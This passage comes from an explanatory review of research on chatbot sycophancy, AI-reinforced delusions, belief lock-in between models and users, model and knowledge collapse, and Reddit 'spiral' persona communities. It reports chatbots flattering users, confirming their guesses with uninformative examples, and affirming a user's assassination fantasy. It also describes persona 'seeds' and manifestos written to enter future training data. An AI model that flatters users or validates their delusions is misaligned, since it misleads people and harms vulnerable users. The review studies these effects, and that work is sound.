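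They think this loop could affect many kinds of people, but that those with existing mental health conditions are probably at greater risk. People with psychosis often reach confident conclusions from very little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a companion that cannot reject them, and then talk less with anyone who might question their ideas.

The paper acknowledges that causation is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports and that some users describe benefits from chatbots, including fewer suicidal thoughts. Its new evidence is a set of 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulations provide some evidence about how a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user, but very little about how a person responds to a paranoid chatbot.

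The main rival explanation is that these people would have become deluded anyway, and that the chatbot only supplied the subject matter. Radio and television have appeared in people's delusions for decades without necessarily causing them. Psychiatric illness also tends to isolate people, and isolated people use chatbots more, so heavy use may result from the illness as well as contribute to it.

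Mehta and colleagues suggest a position between the two. Delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population, and their clinical seriousness depends on how much they preoccupy a person, how firmly the person believes them and how much distress they cause. A chatbot that keeps returning to a harmless belief and confirming it could make it serious without having created it. The transcripts fit this suggestion but can't establish it, since the labels record what people wrote and not their conviction, distress or health. The researchers warn against using the labels for diagnosis.

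Therapists have found that directly contradicting a delusion often fails, and clinicians do not claim that chatbots should simply contradict deluded users. Mehta and colleagues did not study what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected a user.

### How common severe cases are

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as do about 0.01 per cent of messages. Dohnány and colleagues cite 700 million weekly users, of whom 0.07 per cent would be 490,000 people. But the estimate includes people who were ill before they first used ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed.

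In a study of disempowerment released in January 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran an automated analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They classed roughly one in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They did not follow the users to see what they came to believe, so the study does not show how often such distortion occurred.

A rate per conversation can't be converted into a rate per person without knowing how the conversations are distributed among users. The 19 people in the transcript study averaged more than 20,000 messages each, counting both sides. The proportion of people affected could be much smaller than the proportion of conversations if a few users like these account for a large share of the troubling ones, or larger if those conversations are spread thinly across many users.

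These figures suggest that severe cases affect a small share of users but are still numerous, though none of the figures measures how many people a chatbot has led into a false belief. Experiments are better suited to studying how chatbots affect everyone else.

### Experiments in which agreement did harm

Batista and Griffiths showed 557 participants the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of a narrower one, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

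One group saw random sequences of even numbers, which often contradicted people's narrower guesses. In that group, 29.5 per cent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points as people realised that their first idea was wrong. Another group used the chatbot with no special instructions about which sequences to show. Only 5.9 per cent found the rule, and the group's confidence rose by 5 points. Results were similar when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess, with 8.4 per cent finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

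The confirming chatbot never showed participants a sequence that broke the true rule, which was three even numbers. If a participant guessed "increases by two", it might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules and so doesn't help to tell them apart. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically but gave it no instructions about sequences, 11.8 per cent found the rule, a share at least as high as with the ordinary chatbot.

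The experiment had low stakes, took most people about five minutes, and involved theories about even numbers, which nobody was emotionally attached to. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on political views, which people are emotionally attached to. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary version, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

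Brief conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. To separate the effects of facts and validation, the researchers had some chatbots in the third experiment present evidence for one side and others only agree or disagree. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes changed, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This fits the number puzzle, in which the harm came from how the examples were selected.

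In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts, where the chatbot is usually given only one side of the story. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

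They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, and published the results in *Science*. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25 per cent) more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point (10 per cent) lower. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's rating of how right they were rose by 43 per cent in one experiment and 62 per cent in the other.

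Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI didn't affect these judgements, although they said they trusted the AI less. A warm tone didn't matter either. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They had no neutral group, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore shows that the two chatbots left people with different views, but not how far each one moved them from the views they would have reached alone.

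### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. The set came from other economists' earlier research, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks to suit a particular result. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

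Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They then either chose straight away, chose after talking for about three minutes to a chatbot with ordinary instructions, or chose after a similar chat with a chatbot that had an extra line telling it to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each person made some decisions under each of these three conditions. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

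The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It raised 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. If people had taken this support at face value, those who leaned towards giving more or less would have moved further in that direction, widening the gap between the two groups. Conlon and Schwardmann call that gap *polarisation*.

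The gap between the two groups shrank instead. When people decided alone, the groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely choices vary, which lets researchers compare dollars with hours or percentages.) After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a drop of about a fifth. It narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The chatbot pushed people apart by a similar standard in only one task, which asked how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

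Part of the reduction may be an artefact. In a yes-or-no task, someone who would already say yes can only change to no, so any random disturbance makes the groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's confidence in their choices instead, they still found a reduction, but a smaller one of 0.13 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3 per cent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would instead make choices differ more, and only 10 per cent had predicted a reduction at least as large as the one that occurred.

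More sycophancy did push participants towards their first opinion. The chatbot with the extra instruction raised more than three supporting arguments for every opposing one, and its sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice. After talking to it, people ended up about as far apart as if they had decided alone, with no measurable increase in polarisation.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Suppose a resident of Alder, the town with arsenic in its wells, is inclined not to test her water. A chatbot tells her that clear water is a good sign, that tests cost money and that her neighbours seem healthy, but also that arsenic is invisible and that a test costs less than a filter. She had already thought of the three arguments against testing, but the two in favour are new to her. People may also discount praise from a chatbot, as employers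 discount glowing references, or listen more willingly to criticism that comes with some approval.

The results support this explanation in part. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which would not happen if it merely added noise. Extra time to think can't explain the result either, since the effect depended on which arguments the chatbot raised. But people also became more certain of their decisions. The more sycophantic chatbot raised their certainty further while improving their accuracy less, so certainty is a poor guide to how good the advice was.

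To see whether their chatbot was unusually mild, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the one with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has trended slightly upward since 2024, but the trend is too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison covers only the models' first replies, not how they behave after hours of conversation.

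Users did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. They rated it as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that last difference could be chance. In contrast, participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it, but the alternative in that study was a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong. These results would both make sense if users like roughly the amount of agreement that chatbots already provide. Companies would then have little commercial reason to make chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

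### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Whenever researchers compared a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, the agreeable one generally left people closer to their original opinion, including in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Fewer experiments test whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that it left people better off, and they report that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments had no effect on attitudes. Batista and Griffiths compared their ordinary chatbot with a source of random examples. They showed that the chatbot withheld useful evidence, but they did not show that people would have found the rule more often with no chatbot.

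Having no chatbot may be the wrong comparison in some cases. Someone with a tax question might otherwise guess, and a chatbot that has the tax tables will probably help even if it flatters her. Someone who has fallen out with her sister might otherwise ask a friend who knows them both. The chatbot has only her account, so it has less basis for questioning what she says. Agreement is likely to do more harm where the chatbot has little independent information.

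The experiments also differed in what they measured. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured choices, often with money at stake, whereas Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues asked about attitudes and intentions. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's confidence that the right answer lay in the direction of their first leaning, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between the groups by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that chatbots moderate people's choices is stronger than the evidence that they moderate people's beliefs. The decisions also involved few long-held convictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is at stake.

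The length of the conversation may matter even more. The average conversation in their experiment had about nine messages, and participants had first seen the problem only minutes earlier. The people in the transcript study exchanged thousands of messages on subjects that had become central to their lives. In the Bayesian model of the previous section, a chatbot that flatters with true facts pushes the user further into error only once she is already fairly convinced. People with a mild leaning and three minutes to talk would seldom become that convinced.

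Finally, a few people can react very badly without changing the average much. At the rate OpenAI reported for signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 1,500 users would contain about one person with such signs, and even a dramatic change in one participant would hardly affect the results. A chatbot could therefore improve the typical decision and still contribute to thousands of severe cases among hundreds of millions of users. Conlon and Schwardmann did find that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than other participants did, which is evidence against the idea that regular use in itself makes people easier to mislead. But this finding doesn't show what happens to the small number who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

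## How many users of one model could settle on the same error

A chatbot that agrees with everyone confirms whatever each user already believes. Users' mistakes would mostly differ, so flattery alone would not give a society a shared error. For a whole population to settle on one mistake, something has to lead its members toward the same belief. A widely used model could do that if it learns what its users believe, repeats it to all of them, and then learns it from them again as if it were new.

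*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this idea mathematically and looks for signs of the loop in simulated and real conversations. The model describes *lock-in*, a state in which a group's belief no longer moves towards the truth however much new evidence arrives.

### Evidence that returns to its source

Suppose that 100 people each measure the arsenic in the same well every week. Their kits, unlike the one in Alder, are right on average, although any one reading may be too high or too low. Each person keeps a private estimate, the average of her own readings. Its precision (one divided by its variance) measures how confident she should be in it, and grows in proportion to the number of readings.

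All 100 also consult one chatbot, which takes readings of its own and so counts as the 101st member of the group. Each week, three things happen:

1. Every member takes a new reading and updates a private estimate.
2. The chatbot combines its private estimate with what each user last believed. It multiplies the precision that each user claims by λ1 (lambda one), its trust in a user.
3. Each user combines her private estimate with the chatbot's last answer. She multiplies the precision that the chatbot claims by λ2, her trust in the chatbot.

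Members combine estimates by averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A trust value of 1 means accepting another member's claimed precision in full, and 0 means ignoring that member. Qiu and colleagues put these values in a table called the trust matrix, which has a row and a column for every member. Users in this example do not talk to each other, so their trust in one another is zero.

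The users mistakenly treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence. Part of that answer comes from their own earlier beliefs, so they count their readings twice. The chatbot then learns these overconfident beliefs and passes them on to all the users, who count them again.

The chatbot gives a user's belief the weight λ1, and then N − 1 users each give the chatbot's answer the weight λ2, where N is the size of the group. Each trip around this loop therefore multiplies the total weight of a piece of evidence by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2, so repeated evidence loses weight if the product is below 1 and gains weight if it is above 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group learns the truth when the product is at most 1 and locks in when it is greater. In a network of any other shape, the group locks in if the spectral radius of the trust matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is above 1. The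 paper states the theorem for private estimates, which would approach the truth anyway, but the proof concerns the combined beliefs.

### A small difference in trust

With 101 members, the threshold lies at trust values of 0.1, and a small change around that point reverses the outcome.

| | Both trust values 0.09 | Both trust values 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| Weight of one reading after 20 trips around the loop | 0.015 | About 1,500 |
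| Long-run result | The group learns the truth | The group locks in |

In the second group, claimed precision grows exponentially, while new readings add precision only at a steady rate. After enough weeks, a new reading hardly changes anyone's mind, so the early readings determine what the group believes.

Under the theorem, a result is false if it differs from the truth at all. In this example the difference would be small, because the group pools a great deal of evidence before its estimate settles. If all the kits are equally noisy, the group's final error, calculated from the equations, is about 4 per cent of the typical error in a single reading. Someone who ignored the chatbot would need about 650 readings, or more than 12 years of weekly tests, to be as accurate. The harm is that the group stops improving its estimate and becomes far too certain of it, so it would probably fail to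 notice if the arsenic level later changed.

This reassuring figure depends on the errors being unrelated. If every kit has the same fault, as in Alder, pooling cannot remove it. But the group would then reach the wrong answer even without a chatbot, and the loop would only make people more confident in it.

### Are the trust values realistic?

The condition seems easier to meet as a model gains users. With a million users, trust values just above 0.001 would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues note that people give each member of a large group less weight, and a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

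If the chatbot's trust in each user shrinks as 1/(N − 1), the size of the group cancels out and the product is λ2. Lock-in then requires λ2 to exceed 1, so users must trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. That would be reasonable for someone asking about a disease she has never heard of, but strange for someone asking about her own well after testing the water. A chatbot that discounted its users this heavily would also give all of them together the weight of one person, which is too cautious if they have independent evidence. Nobody has measured either trust value for a real model. Lock-in is probably most plausible for facts that few users can observe for themselves.

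For a single user and a chatbot, the condition becomes λ1 × λ2 > 1, which describes a private loop like the individual spirals discussed earlier. Personalising a chatbot therefore replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, without removing the danger.

Real models also learn from sources other than their users, including scientific papers and measurements. In these equations, a steady supply of outside evidence doesn't change the threshold for lock-in, because exponential growth eventually overtakes the evidence, but it does bring the locked-in belief closer to the truth. To prevent lock-in, the evidence would have to change how much people trust the chatbot, for example by showing them that its answers conflict with their readings. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of humans as forces against lock-in, but don't settle how strong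 they are.

The double counting also depends on users not knowing how much of an answer came from their own beliefs. If they knew exactly, they could subtract that part. Real users can't do this, but those who know that chatbots learn from people like them may trust the answers less. Developers could make a similar correction when they train models on people's ratings. Qiu and colleagues argue that preference training currently treats these ratings as an independent source of truth, although the model may have shaped the views behind them.

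### How fast the model learns from its users

In the lock-in model, the chatbot takes in everyone's beliefs at every step, whereas companies retrain real models at intervals. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study how the speed of these updates affects what people come to believe. In their model, each person receives one piece of evidence, only at the start. People then repeatedly average the views of those they listen to until everyone agrees. The best outcome is the plain average of the original evidence, and the researchers measure how far the final consensus is from it.

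A group can miss that target without any AI. Suppose a population has a majority and a minority half as large, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority has 67 per cent of the evidence, but under the equations it has 78 per cent of the influence on the final consensus.

An AI system then averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Its developers choose how much weight each group gets in training, but they don't know exactly how divided the society is or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the system updates too quickly, practically no choice of weights improves the consensus across the whole range of societies they consider, though some choices do if it updates slowly enough. A fast system mostly learns beliefs that it has just influenced, so it reinforces any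 distortion they already contain.

How much weight each group gets in training also matters. In the example, if the majority supplied more than 80 per cent of that weight and both groups relied on the AI equally, the AI would always make the consensus worse. Favouring the minority can help, but only when the groups are moderately separated. Several local systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of one topic, improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with a single global system makes at least one topic worse. Part of this advantage comes from the model's assumption that each local system learns only from informed people. The model also doesn't estimate, in weeks or months, how fast is too fast.

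### A hundred simulated people

To test whether lock-in could happen in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had the small model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy played an expert whose views came from the group. The simulated people repeatedly consulted this expert and updated their opinions, for 200 rounds in the run the paper describes most fully. On all four topics, opinions that began spread out converged near one end of the scale, and the result held across eight runs.

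The instructions may have produced some of that effect. They required each simulated person to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which ruled out a moderate conclusion. The topics were also matters of opinion, such as whether population decline will benefit young people, so the simulation could show that views converged but not that they converged on a falsehood. The simulated people also received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

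Copies of one model may also agree more readily than people would. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had updated their opinions after reading Reddit comments. None of the models could reproduce people's initial opinions, or update faithfully from opinions it had made up itself. Qiu and colleagues started from real opinions, but after the first round each update built on text the model had written.

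*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports a test of groups of AI agents on questions with known answers. Groups that started mostly right converged on the truth, while those that started mostly wrong settled confidently on a wrong answer. Hiding each agent's confidence from the others made no difference, which suggests that these groups were following the majority. The lock-in theorem, by contrast, relies on growing confidence.

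### What happened when ChatGPT changed

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and had a language model list the concepts in the rest. They arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two concepts picked at random from users' messages usually were. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

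Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models. These results give mixed support to the idea that talking to chatbots narrows what people talk about.

The researchers found more consistent results when the website switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the diversity trend bent downward after all three switches they could study, though another measure pointed slightly upward after one. They then followed individual users among the most active 1 per cent, allowing for language, time and other differences. New versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

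Among less active users, diversity tended to rise with use. People may discover new things to do with a chatbot as they gain experience. Alternatively, people who find its answers narrow may stop using it, leaving more varied conversations among those who stay.

A loop between users and model is one possible cause of the drops, but there are others:

- A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people bring it more of those tasks, even if it has learned nothing from its users.
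- A release may attract different people to the website, or lead existing users to move some kinds of work to another model. Following the same people deals with the first of these possibilities but not entirely with the second.
- Something else may have changed at about the same time. The statistical method assumes that other influences change smoothly, and three dates give little protection against coincidence.

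Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why the drops occurred. They also had no evidence that OpenAI trained on these particular conversations, and assumed that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT users in general. A company could test the explanation far better by randomly assigning users to either a version trained on recent conversations or an otherwise identical version not trained on them.

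Even a proven loss of diversity would not show that people had come to believe something false. WildChat records which subjects people raise, and two people can both write about vaccines while holding opposite views of them. People's opinions also become less diverse when they learn. In the lock-in model, the groups with trust values of 0.09 and 0.12 both end in agreement, but only the first agrees on the truth, so measuring diversity would not distinguish them. Researchers would need to ask people questions with known answers, then give them new evidence and see whether they respond to it. A loss of diversity still has some value as a warning sign, since a group that has stopped considering alternatives is less likely to find its mistake.

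### When models learn from other models

A model can also lose variety without changing any person's mind. *Model collapse* is the deterioration that can occur when developers train a model on text that earlier models generated. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the idea widely known.

Sampling alone can make a model lose a rare fact. Suppose that one text in a hundred mentions that clear water can contain arsenic, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. If its successor learns from only 100 of its texts, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions arsenic. In that case the fact disappears, and later generations can recover it only from other sources. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two further causes: a model may be unable to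 represent everything in its training data, and it may learn the data imperfectly. The paper proposes keeping a diversity of models as protection.

The sampling process removes rare falsehoods as well as rare truths. It threatens shared truth most when the common belief is wrong and only a few sources correct it.

Researchers disagree about how much of a threat model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it by whether a model's estimates almost certainly stay away from the true values, and describes an experiment in which the final model's diversity vanishes. *Position* (2025), a paper on these definitions, points out that researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse. The danger also depends on the training data. Human writing that stays in the data gives a rare fact another chance to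 survive, so the worst case is a chain of models that learn only from each other.

Models may already resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, the paper reports that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, gave answers that formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

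Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river and 14 per cent to a weaver, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. An answer could contain more than one. Of the 12 topics they tried, time was also among those with the least varied answers. These findings weaken the claim about two clusters, but the river comparison was still dominant.

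Their stronger objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent were similar enough to count as convergence. The original pairs met that threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But neither team asked people to answer the same requests, and people might also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues could also make the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

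Shared truth is at risk when models make the same mistakes, because checking one against another then gives false reassurance. The metaphor studies don't measure shared mistakes. Similar metaphors matter little for shared truth, and similar answers to factual questions are welcome if they are correct.

Their users may also add variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment with networks of story writers, in which AI-only groups lost diversity while mixed groups of people and AI kept more of it. But a chatbot's memory of past interactions can reduce the diversity of its answers to open-ended tasks, according to *MemBubble* (2026). That study used fixed histories, so it does not show whether the effect grows as a person keeps using the chatbot.

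### Good advice and a shrinking public record

AI could also weaken shared knowledge by giving people correct advice. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) start from the fact that a good decision often needs two kinds of knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published the paper, gives the example of an investor, who needs general knowledge of how shares and bonds work and knowledge of her own situation, such as how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both together, and what they learn about investing in general adds to a pool of knowledge that others can use.

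An AI system that gives a user accurate personal advice saves her the effort of working out her own situation. She then also adds less to the general knowledge that people share, which harms others, but she has no reason to take that into account. In the theoretical model, general knowledge goes out of date, so it shrinks unless people keep renewing it. As it shrinks, further learning becomes less rewarding, and people make even less effort.

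This can end in *knowledge collapse*, where the general stock disappears, if people respond strongly enough to the rewards of learning. In the paper's model, if a 1 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by more than about 4 per cent, a community with very little general knowledge will lose the rest, and accurate enough AI can cause the same collapse even in a knowledgeable community. If people respond less strongly, AI can still reduce general knowledge but does not eliminate it. The paper doesn't measure how strongly people actually respond, which probably varies between subjects.

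In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, but more accurate personal advice can eventually leave society worse off. The Stone Center takes this to support a drastic policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would deprive people of good advice now to prevent a loss of unknown size.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that individuals may contribute too little to public knowledge, but criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge and calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates new general knowledge, and find that the stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though it can still become trapped at a low level. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces one generation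 of identical people with another, without overlap. Including older people who keep and pass on what they know could change the model's conclusions about collapse.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline in knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking the decline to people asking AI for help instead. They also report that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

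Anyone can read an answer on Stack Overflow, and other programmers can correct it or point out that it is out of date. An answer in a private chatbot conversation gets no such scrutiny, and the next person with the same problem has one fewer public source to check a chatbot's answer against. The programmer who asked the chatbot loses nothing herself if its answer was correct, and fewer public posts don't prove that programmers know less.

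## How groups form around beliefs that AI helped to build

People who use the same model can separately pick up the same error. Once they meet, the error becomes harder to correct, because each person's agreement can look to the others like independent confirmation.

A *collective delusion* is a false belief shared by a group whose members, or their AI systems, sustain it by agreeing with one another. The term is not a psychiatric diagnosis. A simple test is whether the belief would weaken if the members stopped hearing from each other and from each other's chatbots.

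### Three groups of a thousand people

A thousand people could each have a private delusion that a chatbot agrees with. One might believe his theory overturns physics, and another that his neighbours are spying on him. They may all need help, but this is not a collective delusion because they have no belief in common.

A thousand people who have never met might all believe that a certain herb removes arsenic from water because chatbots running on the same model told them so. They share an error but do not reinforce it in each other. The case is less clear if developers train the model on these conversations, since the model could then pass confirmation from one user to the next, as in the lock-in loop.

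Finally, suppose a thousand believers in the herb belong to an online forum where they post their chatbots' replies as proof. When one of them starts to doubt, the others show her that their chatbots agree with them. This group clearly has a collective delusion.

The forum also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose a member starts at even odds and multiplies her odds that the belief is true by 1.5 for each chatbot that endorses it. Ten endorsements would make her 98 per cent confident. But if all ten chatbots run on one model and answered similar leading questions, their replies may be worth little more than a single endorsement, which would justify only 60 per cent confidence.

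Alder's residents share an error because their test kit is faulty, but they don't necessarily have a collective delusion, since a better kit might be enough to change their minds. The forum's members, by contrast, could ask their chatbots to explain away the new result and then post the explanations.

### How a chatbot can make a belief feel shared

A person can feel that a belief is shared before she has met anyone else who holds it. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, explains this with distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and the things or people she relies on. In the standard example, a man with Alzheimer's disease keeps a museum's address in a notebook and relies on it as other visitors rely on memory. People can support each other's memory in a similar way. When a long-married couple recall an event together, they add details to each other's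 memories and assure each other that it happened that way.

Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that we depend on such assurance for our sense of what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask her partner whether he hears it too. A chatbot can serve as both notebook and partner, because it stores and organises a user's ideas and responds to them. Its agreement can feel like social support even to people who know it is not a person. But it usually builds on the user's account of her life, which it has few ways to check. If she asks how to recover an inheritance her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it may suggest hiring a lawyer without questioning whether the inheritance exists.

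Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told Sarai, his companion chatbot on the app Replika, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis. Osler suggests that Sarai's replies made Chail's fantasy feel like a shared reality, and speculates that this may have helped turn his belief into action.

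An obvious objection is that a chatbot is not a community. Chail could not learn from Sarai's approval what other people believed, so that approval could not create common knowledge. Sarai also could not recruit anyone or defend his story to a third person. Osler points out that joining a cult or conspiracy group takes effort because a person has to find like-minded people, while a chatbot is available at once. This makes a chatbot's support easier to get, but the members of a human group have their own interests and experiences, and can quarrel, leave or expose a fraud.

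*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026), a later paper, fits this objection. It describes an "existential drift" in which people continue to feel rooted in a shared reality while their world becomes more private. Nielsen and Osler are sceptical of "AI psychosis" as a new diagnosis, and the drift they describe need not involve delusion. Both papers offer philosophical analysis rather than experiments. If the papers are right, a chatbot on its own produces only a feeling of shared belief, but someone with that feeling may arrive at a forum convinced that her idea has already passed a check.

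### The spiral communities

The best-documented groups of this kind appeared on Reddit in 2025. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot "personas" with a strong interest in spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Lopez searched by hand through "hundreds if not thousands of possible accounts" on Reddit and a few other websites. These were only candidates, and she does not estimate how many people took part, so the size of these communities is unknown.

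Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a trickle of cases and a sharp rise at the start of April. Nearly all began with ChatGPT, usually GPT-4o. In the typical case, a user reported having "awakened" the chatbot, introduced its persona on Reddit, and gradually let it write most of the account's posts. Many users then started projects to spread the personas:

- *Seeds* are prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked.
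- *Spores* are files that describe one persona in enough detail for a user to recreate it later or on another model.
- Users founded subreddits, Discord groups and websites, where they shared seeds and spores and promoted a loose quasi-religious outlook called Spiralism.
- They also published long manifestos, many of them explicitly intended to enter the training data of future models.

In some of these forums, users passed messages between their chatbots, whose personas affirmed each other's self-awareness at length. This resembles the herb forum, with chatbots confirming one another.

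Lopez believes that the main themes arose independently in most cases, citing users who were upset that others seemed to have copied or stolen their insights. A simple explanation is that these users shared a model, which can produce similar ideas from similar prompts. Someone who doesn't know this may take a stranger's having the same revelation as strong confirmation. But seeds and forum posts also spread the themes directly, and Lopez is unsure how far, if at all, the users shared a coherent ideology.

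Whether these groups had a collective delusion depends on the belief. Some experts and philosophers take the possibility of conscious AI seriously, so believing in it is not automatically delusional. Claims about secret messages are easier to test. The personas often wrote in rows of emojis and alchemical symbols, and Lopez asked several models to translate one such text. Most of the translations were about freedom and connection, but one was advice on protecting human imagination, and another model found no meaning in the text. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed something, though not very accurately, so a group that treated them as a precise language would be wrong.

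Lopez's comparison of the personas with parasites is also open to dispute. She thinks most of the personas harmed their users by reinforcing false beliefs, although few users became psychotic and some seemed to benefit. One commenter objected that she had described the texts in detail but said little about what the users believed, and argued that if they thought they were helping conscious beings in trouble, their behaviour was misguided altruism. Lopez replied that altruism played a part, but that the personas had also given many users an inflated sense of their own importance.

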